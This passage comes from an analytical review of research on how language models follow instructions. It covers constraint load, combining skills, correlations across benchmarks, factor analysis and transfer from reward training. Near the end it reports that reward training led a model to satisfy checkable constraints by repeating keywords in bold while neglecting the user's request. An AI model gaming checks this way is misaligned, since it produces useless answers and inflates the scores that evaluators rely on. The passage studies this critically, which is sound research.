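Differences in difficulty among constraints can also raise the rate, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose a model meets half of the constraint types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, averaging 50%. If every prompt pairs two constraints of equal difficulty, the model meets both in (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41% of responses. If every prompt pairs an easy constraint with a hard one, it meets both in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Random pairing gives 25%, which is the product of the averages. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, discarding impossible sets may have brought easy constraints together, since some constraints are compatible with almost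 any other.

The study supports its claim with correlations between pairs of constraints, which averaged only 0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1. The few high values occur where one mistake can break both constraints. For example, the correlation between "exactly five sentences" and "the first letters of your five sentences spell DREAM" was 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

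But a weak correlation has a larger effect with eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard formula for equally correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 raises the expected average over the 15 models from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

The rest may come from failures that affect a whole response. The prompts told models to mark where their answer began and ended, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the checkers scored everything it wrote, including its reasoning, and many constraints failed together. Its marked answers tended to meet all the constraints. In prompts with eight constraints, Gemini met each one 30.2% of the time on average. If its failures were independent, it would meet all eight in less than 0.01% of responses. If every response met either all eight or none, it would meet all eight in 30.2% of responses,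 which alone would add two points to the average of the 15 models. The published correlations are medians across models, so strong correlations in a few models hardly affect them.

With eight constraints, Vasileva's own comparison finds a success rate about four points higher than independence predicts, which agrees with these estimates. (The comparison is unreliable for short prompts. It reports an excess of 26 points with a single constraint, where there is nothing to combine, presumably because its predictions use rates averaged over prompts of every length.) Independence therefore describes most pairs of constraints in most models fairly well, but it predicts poorly how often a whole response succeeds.

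### Gradual decline or phase transition

The fitted curve for the all-constraints rate is e^(−0.376k) plus 0.3 percentage points, where k is the number of constraints. Apart from the small constant, each added constraint removes the same share of the remaining successes, about 31%. The paper calls the decline a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing, but the curve has no abrupt change at five or six constraints. The number of constraints a model can manage also depends on the success rate chosen as the standard. If the standard were 90% instead of one half, most models would manage one or two.

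Mathematicians use the term for random logic puzzles with many variables and conditions. As the puzzles get larger, the change from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable happens over a narrower range of the ratio of conditions to variables. Vasileva notes that this change depends on interactions among conditions, while the decline in language models can occur without them, so "compounding errors" would describe the result better.

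Nor is the smooth curve evidence of independence. The average per-constraint rate itself falls with load, following 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1). If failures were independent, the all-constraints rate for a model with those rates would be

0.72^k × 0.922^(k(k−1)),

and the second factor makes it fall faster than any exponential curve. Averaging over unequal models has the opposite effect, because the best models contribute most of the successes that remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar effect of averaging when models make repeated attempts at a problem. On any one problem, the shortfall from certain success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but across many problems the average improves much more slowly.

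### What load shows about the three explanations

In the best results, GPT-5.5 met all six arbitrary requirements at least half of the time. Habit can't explain this, because an ordinary short essay will almost never meet them all.

Weak correlations between failures on different constraints would be expected if the model had a separate skill for each constraint, but a general mechanism could also produce them. A single process could handle the constraints one at a time and make unrelated errors on some of them. Failures would cluster only if the mechanism failed as a whole, for instance by losing the instruction altogether. Independent failures are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

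The fall in the per-constraint rate is more informative. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone, 80.2% in sets of eight and 53.0% in sets of twelve. If the skills shared nothing and did not interfere with each other, the rate would stay at 98.4%, and the model would meet all eight constraints 88% of the time. Constraints therefore affect one another, even though failures on particular pairs seldom coincide. They may compete for something inside the model, or just leave fewer acceptable ways to write the response.

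Other studies give some support to each possibility. *Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions in which only one part applies at a time. For example, a model is told to describe a painting in Chinese if it contains an animal and otherwise in English, and is given the *Mona Lisa*. The paper's method identifies the part that applies and reduces the model's attention to the others. This improved compliance without further training, which is causal evidence that irrelevant parts of an instruction can interfere. The result may not carry over to Constraint Saturation Evaluation, where every constraint applies throughout.

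In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on long documents with up to 80 constraints, most of which applied to a single section. For example, one section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" three times. GPT-5.5 earned an average of 96% of the available score. The researchers then held the number of constraints in a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Each increase lowered the leading models' scores on that section by 1.5% or less, but lowered the small GPT-5 nano's score by 5.5%. So for strong models, a long list of constraints does little harm in itself if most of them apply to other parts of the text.

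Scores were lower when every constraint applied to the whole response, although those prompts had far fewer constraints. No model scored above 85%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 71%. This suggests that the difficulty comes from meeting several requirements with the same words. But GPT-5 nano also averaged 71% on these prompts, so they may not measure the ability to handle several constraints at once very well. Many of the constraints were scored by a model judge that agreed only moderately with human annotators. The scores are also weighted shares of constraints met, so they can't be compared with the share of responses that meet every constraint.

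In the programming tests of *SWE-IF* (2025), models also followed instructions better when they received them one at a time over successive edits than all at once. With three or more instructions, most of the leading models satisfied all of them less than half of the time. The paper attributes this to the success rates for individual instructions multiplying together, but a model that followed each instruction 90% of the time would satisfy three together 73% of the time if the instructions didn't affect one another. Either the rates for individual instructions were well below 90%, or the instructions also interfered with one another.

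### Combinations held out of training

Constraint Saturation Evaluation almost certainly tests models on new combinations of constraints as well as on many constraints at once. Its 36 constraint types can form about 5.3 million compatible sets of eight, so a model is unlikely to have trained on any particular set. But there is no comparison set of combinations that the models were trained on, and some of the individual constraints may also be new to them. The results therefore can't show how much of the decline in performance is due to novelty.

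A direct test is to train a model on some combinations of constraints and test it on others. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, describe the simplest case, in which some training prompts contain requirement A and some contain requirement B, but none contain both. Studies that do this with ordinary writing constraints seem to be rare or missing, and the closest evidence comes from artificial tasks.

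Kong and colleagues trained language models to transform strings of letters by applying chains of three functions, then tested them on longer or otherwise new chains. Each task specified which results to pass from one function to the next. Supervised fine-tuning alone tends to produce models that imitate familiar solutions. After reinforcement learning on combined tasks, the models could apply the individual functions about as well as models trained on them directly, and could also recombine them in new ways.

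They attribute this to what a model can learn from each kind of training. If a function always appears in the same surroundings in the worked examples, a model can reproduce the examples perfectly without learning which part of the solution belongs to that function. In reinforcement learning, the model tries variations and can learn from the rewards which parts matter. This works only if the model already produces the useful variation sometimes and that variation succeeds more often than the alternatives.

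In one of their experiments, the researchers left a function out of reinforcement learning. Later practice on that function alone did not restore the model's ability to combine it with others; only practice on combinations that included it did. So a model partly has to learn to combine each skill separately, beyond learning the skill itself. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that training on up to five or six constraints per request improved scores even on tests with at most two or three.

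Training on single skills can still lead to some success on combinations. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) reports training models on individual skills and testing them on combinations of three for which they had received no training examples. In the best method, the training examples for each skill contained reasoning written in a form designed to be combined. Models trained this way solved 86.7% of string tasks, compared with 82.3% for models trained on ordinary reasoning examples in the same set-up. Skill-Mix, the task closest to writing under constraints, requires a short text that displays several language skills at once. On this task, the best method's models displayed 61.0% of the required skills but earned full marks on only 33.1% of texts. The results are weaker evidence of success on new combinations than they seem, because the models may have seen similar combinations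 during pretraining.

Combining skills also depends on having learned each one. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little when the new task also required an untrained skill, such as dividing points along a chosen dimension. Gains were also modest when the same tasks were written in everyday language instead of formal notation. A model that fails a new combination may therefore lack one of the required skills, or may not recognise a familiar one in new wording.

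Examples in the prompt are not a reliable substitute for training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks, then asked the models to do a task that combined those simple tasks. The examples sometimes made performance worse, because the models had trouble working out which skill each step needed. Matching each example to its step in the combined task improved performance.

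The cleanest design comes from image generation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) lists every combination of features such as colour and shape, trains models on a fraction of them, and tests them on the rest. Every colour and shape appears in training, so a failure can't be due to an unfamiliar colour or shape. Training on more combinations helped more than training on more images of each. With 75% of the colour and shape combinations in training, the models got both features right in every withheld combination. In SCAN, by contrast, "jump" appeared in no training combinations, which may be one reason it was so hard.

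The same design would work for writing constraints. Researchers could divide pairs of constraints into two groups and train one copy of a model on each group, with every constraint appearing in both. Each pair would then be new to only one copy, so comparing the two copies on that pair would control for its difficulty, which load tests and comparisons between different pairs cannot do. If models follow instructions by a general mechanism, the copy that had not trained on a pair should do as well as the copy that had, apart from chance differences. A large gap would favour separate skills. If the gap shrank as the number of trained pairs grew, as it did for colour and shape, the models would be learning a way of combining constraints that extends to pairs they had not practised.

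## Whether models that pass one test pass the others

Comparing the same models across several tests gives another kind of evidence. If models follow instructions by a general mechanism, those that avoid lists when told to should also tend to do well at making deliberate typos and following reworded word-count instructions. Success on one test should be a poor predictor of success on the others if models rely on separate skills.

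### What a correlation between tests could show

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Correlations between tests are hard to interpret, mainly because most scores improve as models get larger. If avoiding lists and producing typos were entirely separate skills, but larger models were better at both, the two scores would still be strongly correlated across models.

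One way to write the score of model i on test j is

score(i, j) = aⱼ + bⱼGᵢ + cⱼMᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

G is the model's general ability, including the effect of its size. M is how well the model's shared process for following instructions works, if it has one. The last term covers separate skills and chance. a, b and c are constants for each test.

If c is zero on every test and the separate skills are unrelated, the correlation between tests A and B is just the product of their correlations with general ability. Two tests that each correlate 0.8 with ability would therefore correlate 0.64 with each other, without any shared process. A partial correlation removes this effect:

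r(AB, given G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²)(1 − r(BG)²)).

An observed correlation of 0.64 would leave a partial correlation of zero, while an observed 0.85 would leave 0.58.

Even after controlling for general ability, scores on the tests could correlate because a developer with a large budget for instruction data can train its models on each kind of instruction separately. Controlling for general ability can also remove some of the effect of a shared process, because tests of general ability consist of instructions too, and a better shared process would probably raise those scores as well. If every model had an equally good shared process, the tests might not correlate at all. Correlations describe how models differ, so they are only indirect evidence of how any one model works.

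### Changes in rank

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came 5th on IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*, the benchmark of counter-conventional instructions. The comparison seems to have covered 15 models, so 15th was probably last place. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top on both.

Part of such a fall in rank could come from chance on IFEval, where good models have nearly equal scores. For a model that passes 90% of 541 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a few lucky passes can move it several places. But luck can't explain Qwen's score of about 40 on the English counter-conventional items, which was 35 points below the best.

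The fall is better evidence about reasoning than about instruction following in general. Models that answer directly tended to rank much lower on *Inverse IFEval* than on IFEval, and the version of this Qwen model that reasons first scored 14 points higher than the direct version. Separate skills would explain the fall if Alibaba trained the direct version to follow IFEval's constraints but not to write typos or wrong answers on request. An equally good explanation is that the model uses one process for both tests but needs to reason in writing to overcome a strong convention.

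Google's Gemma 3 27B moved the other way, from 17th of 26 open models on IFEval to 7th when Dong and colleagues required success on every prompt in sets of ten related prompts. They use this change to argue that reliability across related prompts is a "second-order property" distinct from accuracy. However, the scores were close. Places 7 to 17 on IFEval lie within 3.3 points, and places 2 to 8 on the ten-prompt sets lie within 2.2 points, or about 12 of the 541 sets.

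Gemma was also an exception. Across all 26 models, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.88. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each set of ten includes the original IFEval prompt. We would expect the rest if better models do better on both, for whatever reason.

Larger reversals appear between tests that share no prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash came 5th of 22 models on the English items of *Inverse IFEval*, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came last. Camassa and Shiller tested instructions that conflicted with planted replies. On tasks, Qwen complied 42% of the time and Gemini 19%, but with fixed outputs both complied less than 5% of the time. Reasoning may account for part of the reversal. *Inverse IFEval* describes Gemini as reasoning on a reduced budget, while Camassa and Shiller don't list it among the models they ran with reasoning on.

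### Profiles within one benchmark

*Inverse IFEval* avoids some of these problems because the same 22 models answered all eight types of item under the same conditions. Two of the models had sharply different patterns of scores across those types.

| Model | Question correction, English | Question correction, Chinese | Incorrect answers, English | Incorrect answers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
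| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9 | 59.3 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 29.6 | 39.3 | 90.3 | 97.5 |

General ability can't explain this pattern, because each model is far ahead of the other on one type. The pattern also appears in both languages, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The next table gives rank correlations between pairs of types for all 22 models in English. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models come in the same order on both types.

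| Types compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Textual flaws and counterfactual answering | 0.91 |
| Textual flaws and incorrect answers | 0.72 |
| Unusual formatting and incorrect answers | 0.47 |
| Question correction and incorrect answers | 0.12 |
| Uncommented code and incorrect answers | about 0 |

Misspelling words and answering according to a false passage look quite different, so the close agreement between models' results on the two is what we would expect if models follow instructions by a general mechanism. The agreement isn't due only to the difference between models that reason and models that don't, because the correlation falls only to 0.84 when the six models that appear to answer directly are left out.

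However, the same ten models took the top ten places on both types, and all ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or ByteDance. These companies' models may have been more capable in general, or their training may have covered more kinds of instruction. The benchmark doesn't measure general ability separately, so its scores can't be corrected for it.

The low correlations are also ambiguous. Question correction rewards initiative more than obedience, and writing code without comments may not go against a convention, so scores on these two types might not correlate with scores on the others even if models have a general mechanism. The correlation of 0.47 between formatting and incorrect answers is harder to explain away, because both types clearly require models to depart from their normal behaviour. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, ranked 2nd of the 22 models on formatting but 17th on incorrect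 answers.

### Differences that could reflect policy

Some of these differences may come from what developers want their models to do. Developers could disagree about whether a model should give false answers on request, and about whether it should correct a faulty multiple-choice question or choose the nearest option. Claude Opus 4 worked out the right weight for the empty cup before it chose a wrong option, so at least that failure was not due to inability.

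A developer's policy could therefore affect scores on incorrect answers, question correction and perhaps counterfactual answering. It is less likely to explain why models fail to place three typos or to leave out comments, since a developer has little reason to forbid either.

Some evidence suggests that policy is not the main reason for low scores on incorrect answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 58 in English and 95 in Chinese, and a policy on honesty is unlikely to depend on the language. A single company-wide policy also cannot explain OpenAI's results in English, which ranged from 31 for GPT-4.1 to 94 for o3-mini, although OpenAI may have trained the two models differently on this point.

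If policy does lower some scores, it will weaken the correlations between types even when one process handles every instruction the model doesn't refuse. Besides counting refusals separately, researchers could compare only types that developers are unlikely to object to.

### Correlations across 13 models

Camassa and Shiller compared models' resistance to planted replies with their scores on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, and on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. For fixed outputs, neither correlation was statistically significant (both p > 0.28). For tasks, the correlation was 0.55 with IFBench (p = 0.052) and 0.35 with GPQA (p = 0.24).

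The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the true correlation were zero, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The IFBench result narrowly misses that threshold, but the uncertainty of the estimate matters more. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from about 0 to 0.84, so the data are consistent with almost anything from no correlation to a very strong one.

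The fixed-output results are just as uncertain. With 13 models, a p-value above 0.28 means the observed correlation was no larger than about 0.32, which is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.74. If the true correlation were 0.5, testing 13 models would give a significant result about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 29 models, and detecting a true correlation of 0.3 that often would take about 85.

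These calculations assume that the models are independent. The 13 models came from eight developers, and models from one developer often share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Making four comparisons also increased the probability of getting a low p-value by chance. If all four true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.052 or lower about 19% of the time.

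Camassa and Shiller conclude from the different results for tasks and fixed outputs that resistance with fixed outputs is a distinct property, unrelated to general intelligence. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because a difference between 0.55 and 0.32 could easily arise by chance. The two kinds of resistance are also correlated in their scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 and a confidence interval well above zero even with 13 models. Models therefore seem to differ in a general tendency to resist patterns, whether the instruction requires "USA" or a translation into Russian. The results don't show whether that tendency is related to following unfamiliar constraints.

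### Instruction following as a statistical factor

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. Psychologists use it to study intelligence and personality. When researchers apply it to language models, it can produce a factor that they name "instruction following".

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, analysed 12 benchmarks from two public leaderboards. They wanted to predict the scores of large models from those of smaller ones, and they represented each model's scores by

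η = Λθ + b.

Here η contains the transformed benchmark scores, θ the model's levels of a few hidden skills, Λ the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each skill), and b a constant for each benchmark. The skill levels depend on the model's size, the amount of training text, and a term for each model family that accounts for differences in data and later training.

The version with three skills predicted best on the combined leaderboards. The researchers named the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following after examining the loadings. In every model family they plotted, instruction-tuned models had much more of the instruction-following skill than their base models. This increase was larger than the variation due to size and training text, so the skill doesn't just reflect model size.

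The instruction-following skill that Maia Polo and colleagues identify is also not evidence of a general mechanism. IFEval was the only one of the 12 benchmarks that tested instruction following, and it is the one they cite when naming the skill. A factor that depends mainly on one test can show that this test differs from mathematics and common-sense questions, but not that it shares anything with tests involving deliberate typos or planted replies. The skill's increase after instruction tuning could reflect practice on the kinds of constraint IFEval uses.

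The factor also depends on choices by the researchers. In the version with two skills, instruction following merged with other abilities, and in the version with four, the interpretation no longer held. Even with a fixed number of skills, the scores don't determine a unique set. For any invertible matrix R,

Λθ = (ΛR⁻¹)(Rθ),

so a different set of skills with different loadings fits exactly as well. Maia Polo and colleagues chose a set that was easy to interpret, which is standard practice, but another choice could have divided the abilities differently.

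In later work, it is also unclear what the instruction-following factor means. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) again identifies its instruction-following skill with IFEval. The instruction-following factor in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) depends heavily on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and SQuALITY, a summarising task. Neither resembles IFEval, which tests instructions such as exact word counts and forbidden commas, so the shared name is not evidence that the two factors measure the same thing.

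Model size remains a problem for many such analyses. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when ordinary factor models are fitted to benchmark scores, the main factor often mostly reflects the number of parameters. When Kearns let size influence the hidden abilities directly, that factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than abilities estimated with an existing scaling method. The data came from reasoning and language puzzles, so the study is a reason for caution about the method but isn't evidence about how models follow instructions.

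A more informative analysis would test many models with the same reasoning settings, using several tests of each kind, including counter-conventional formatting, rewording and planted replies. The case for a general mechanism would be stronger if one factor still linked scores across the tests after controlling for model size and general ability, and also predicted results on a kind of instruction left out of the analysis. Practice on many separate skills could still produce such a factor, unless the models' training had also left out that kind of instruction.

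Comparing models of equal size removes one of these complications. Meta's Llama 3.1 and the newer Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained them differently. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3.3 passed 71.0% of the full sets of related prompts, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3.1. In the tests by Camassa and Shiller, Llama 3.3 still gave the required fixed output 95% of the time after 50 planted replies, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1. The newer model therefore did better on two very different tests. Its training may have improved a process that both tests depend on, or Meta may have trained for each kind of reliability separately.

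## What changing the training shows

An outsider who compares the scores of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 doesn't know which kinds of instruction Meta added to the training between them. Researchers who train a model themselves know which kinds it was trained on. They can leave one kind out and test the model on it afterwards, or corrupt the instructions during training and see whether the model does worse.

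Researchers don't fully control what a model has been trained on, because most experiments start from a pretrained model that may already have been trained on similar instructions. But two copies of one pretrained model have had the same pretraining, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the later training.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Early experiments of this kind suggested that the content of an instruction hardly mattered. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Instructive templates asked the right question. Misleading ones asked a different question, such as whether the text was grammatical. Irrelevant ones inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes,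 and null templates added no text to the two sentences. They then trained models on 4 to 256 examples in each template, except for GPT-3, which they couldn't easily fine-tune, so they put examples in its prompt instead.

Every model learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Results with misleading templates varied, though most models did worse with at least one kind. Models usually did much worse with null templates than with the rest. The required answer words mattered far more than the template. For one small model with 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points.

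T0++, a model fine-tuned on hundreds of prompts, could do the task without any examples. It was the only model to show a significant difference between instructive templates and every other category. Even so, it scored 78% both with a proper question and with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ seems to have compared the two sentences by default. It can't have learned to do so from training on this task, because its developers had left the task out of its fine-tuning.

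Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with paid online participants. Each participant began with a test item, so no earlier items could reveal the task. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences for which the prompt's question and the usual inference question always had opposite answers.

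With irrelevant prompts, both people and models answered the inference question, which is whether the second sentence follows from the first. When the prompt was a remark about Middle English, people scored 79% on the inference task and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. Answering the inference question is therefore a sensible guess when a prompt contains no usable instruction, and it doesn't count against a model. With misleading prompts, people answered the question they were asked, while T0++, Google's Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the inference question. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied greatly between prompts. When a prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 answered the inference question every time.

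So the misleading prompts, unlike the irrelevant ones, are good evidence of habit in the older models. Later models do much better when the instruction conflicts with the usual task, as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did when Farajidizaji and Raina asked for wrong answers. But irrelevant text can still hurt their performance. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the formatting instruction cut its success rate from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder "final answer", copied literally from the instruction, instead of the number.

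### Emptied definitions and false examples

Another way to find out whether training teaches the content of instructions is to remove that content. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Normally each prompt contained a written definition of the task and some worked examples. In one experiment they reduced the definitions to a list of possible labels for classification tasks and deleted them entirely for tasks that required written text. In another they kept the definitions but used examples with the right format and wrong answers.

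Kung and Peng found that models trained and tested with emptied definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones. False examples in training did little harm when the model saw 50 or fewer training items per task, and only slight harm with 200. Random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. Fine-tuning on a single item per task raised the model's score from about 13% to 43%, and the share of its answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Most of that early gain could therefore come from learning the answer format. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so the model learned something beyond the format.

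The prompts with emptied definitions still contained two correct examples, from which a model could work out the task, and the prompts with false examples still contained a correct definition. The results show that the model could do without either source of information when it had the other, but not that it would have ignored a definition that was its only information about the task.

Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Removing the definitions from its prompts lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 points on tasks that required it to write text, so its output depended on the definitions. The drop may overstate this dependence because Alpaca, unlike the other models, had no chance to get used to prompts without definitions. Newer tests avoid the guessing problem by requiring, for example, an answer of exactly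 eight words.

### Instruction following without instruction training

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on 1,030 good responses with each request left blank. A model judge compared these models' responses with those of the same base models trained on both the requests and the responses. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

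| Training of Llama 2 7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Responses only | 43.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics problems only | 23.7% |
| Poems only | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% |
| None, with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

The model trained only on responses answered most requests sensibly, although nothing in its fine-tuning connected a response to a request. The researchers checked whether the training responses had revealed the requests by restating them. Fewer than 10% began with a restatement, and removing the restatements made almost no difference.

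Models trained on a narrow task also followed other kinds of instructions. A model trained only to write poems wrote biographies when asked. The mathematics model answered general questions in ordinary prose, but usually added the line of hash marks and a number that had ended every training answer. Only the chess model failed, answering almost every request with a game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all chess games open with the same few moves, which would make those moves an unusually strong convention.

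The three rules made the response more likely to end as it got longer, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 fixed words and symbols. None of the rules depends on the request, so the connection between request and response must have come from the base model.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning teaches each kind of instruction separately. They suggest that pretraining has already connected requests with suitable responses, and that fine-tuning mostly gets the model to use those connections. The base model also gave a higher probability to a request's real response than to another response chosen at random 80.4% of the time, about as often as the fine-tuned model. But this could be due to topic alone, because text about tiramisu is likely to follow a request that mentions tiramisu. Pretraining might also have included instructions, although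 OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and its results were similar to Llama's in most respects.

Ordinary requests are also a weak test of whether a model follows instructions by a general mechanism. A recipe is the conventional response to a request for a recipe, so a model may write one without using a process that could handle "no lists" or "exactly eight words". Models need much more training to follow precise constraints.

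### Training on one set of constraints and testing on another

In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraint types, and IFTrain, a set of 29 types for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They attached the IFBench constraints to 300 previously unreleased requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. They trained the model on the IFTrain types and the 25 types from IFEval, rewarding it for each constraint its response met. The model had therefore practised the types in IFEval but not those in IFBench.

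| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 28.9 as Tülu's starting score on IFBench. That is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model, while the training started from an earlier version.)

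All three models gained at least as many points on unpractised types as on practised ones. If a model had learned one isolated skill for each trained type, its IFBench score would have stayed the same. But point gains can mislead when the starting scores differ so much. Training removed 59% of Tülu's failures on practised types and 26% of those on unpractised types. Qwen shows a similar difference, but for OLMo 2 both figures are about a third.

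The unpractised constraint types also overlapped with the practised ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain to exercise what they call the basic building blocks of constraints, such as copying from the prompt, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests many of the same operations. Tülu's scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's constraints about words and from 35.2 to 64.3 on those about format. The results make it unlikely that the model has a separate skill for each constraint, but it could still have one skill for counting, another for copying and so on.

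### Narrower tests of transfer

In another set of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues kept all 29 IFTrain types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 types from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores depended much less on the number added. Training on IFEval's types therefore helped mainly with those types. The 29 IFTrain types may already have supplied most of what transfers, so varying their number would be more informative.

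Another set of runs kept the constraint types the same but changed the numbers in them. For example, one model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this always did worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better. A model that had learned what "at most N sentences" means shouldn't depend on which values of N it practised. But many ordinary answers meet a limit of 30 sentences by accident, and a model learns little about limits from a response that earns its reward that way. Training and testing on separate ranges of exact sentence counts would be a fairer test.

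They also left some categories of IFEval constraints out of training. Removing the length or keyword constraints hurt performance most, while removing those on capital letters or format had little effect. Before training, Tülu already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capitals, but only 68.6% of the length constraints. Removing the format or capitals constraints may therefore have had little effect because the model had little left to learn about them, not because it transferred what it learned from the other categories.

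Changing where the constraint appeared hurt performance less. In a second version of the tests, the user makes a request, receives an answer, and then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on this version of IFBench after training only on single messages, and 68.6 after training on the rewriting format. The paper gives no score for the model before training, so the size of the gain is unknown, but what the model learned didn't depend on the layout of the training prompts.

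In one comparison, the advantage of reinforcement learning was mostly limited to the practised types. The researchers used the same prompts and checkers to train one copy of Tülu by reinforcement learning and another on pairs of good and bad responses. The first scored 89.65 and the second 79.67 on IFEval, which tests practised types, but they scored 30.6 and 29.3 on IFBench, which tests unpractised ones. Both IFBench scores are far below the final recipe's 44.6, so transfer to unpractised types depends heavily on the details of training.

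Later studies also report transfer. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in which the model supplies its own training signal, and reports improvement on benchmarks whose constraints differ entirely from those in training. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval to test constraint types practised in training and IFBench as its main test of types that were not.

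### The cost to answer quality

Tülu's gains on both tests came with worse answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares general responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on mathematics and knowledge tests changed by at most about two points. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the responses answered the request without the constraint, and it gave higher ratings to the ones from before training. In the most extreme example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required at least 972 words and several keywords. The response was just the keywords in bold type, repeated over and over.

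To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a preference model, which raised AlpacaEval back to 31.6. IFEval fell only to 86.1, but IFBench fell to 30. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, yet it cancels about three quarters of the gain on instruction types the model had not practised. The model trained for only 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

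Yoon and colleagues found that the damage extends to other kinds of instruction. They repeated the reward training in five model set-ups and tested the models on three benchmarks that score responses against written criteria, many of which no program could check. The models scored higher than they had before the training in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On one benchmark, the smallest model without reasoning fell from 51.1 to 40.9 on constraints about usefulness, while its score on format constraints hardly changed. Training on checkable constraints therefore improved performance on new checkable constraints but made the models worse at much else.

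They then changed the reward. For each training prompt, they took two answers from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without, and measured how probable each was as a reply to the request without the constraint. A response that met a constraint received a bonus if its probability lay between the two, and no reward if it lay above both. Under this reward, the models beat their starting points in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and answer quality held steady. The average IFBench score rose by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 under the plain reward, so some of the larger gain probably came from neglecting the request.

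Training can also reward models for meeting criteria written by experts, instead of using a program to assign the reward. Goldstein and colleagues cite two projects that did this, and the models' scores rose on instruction-following tests left out of training.

### How to weigh a gain from reward training

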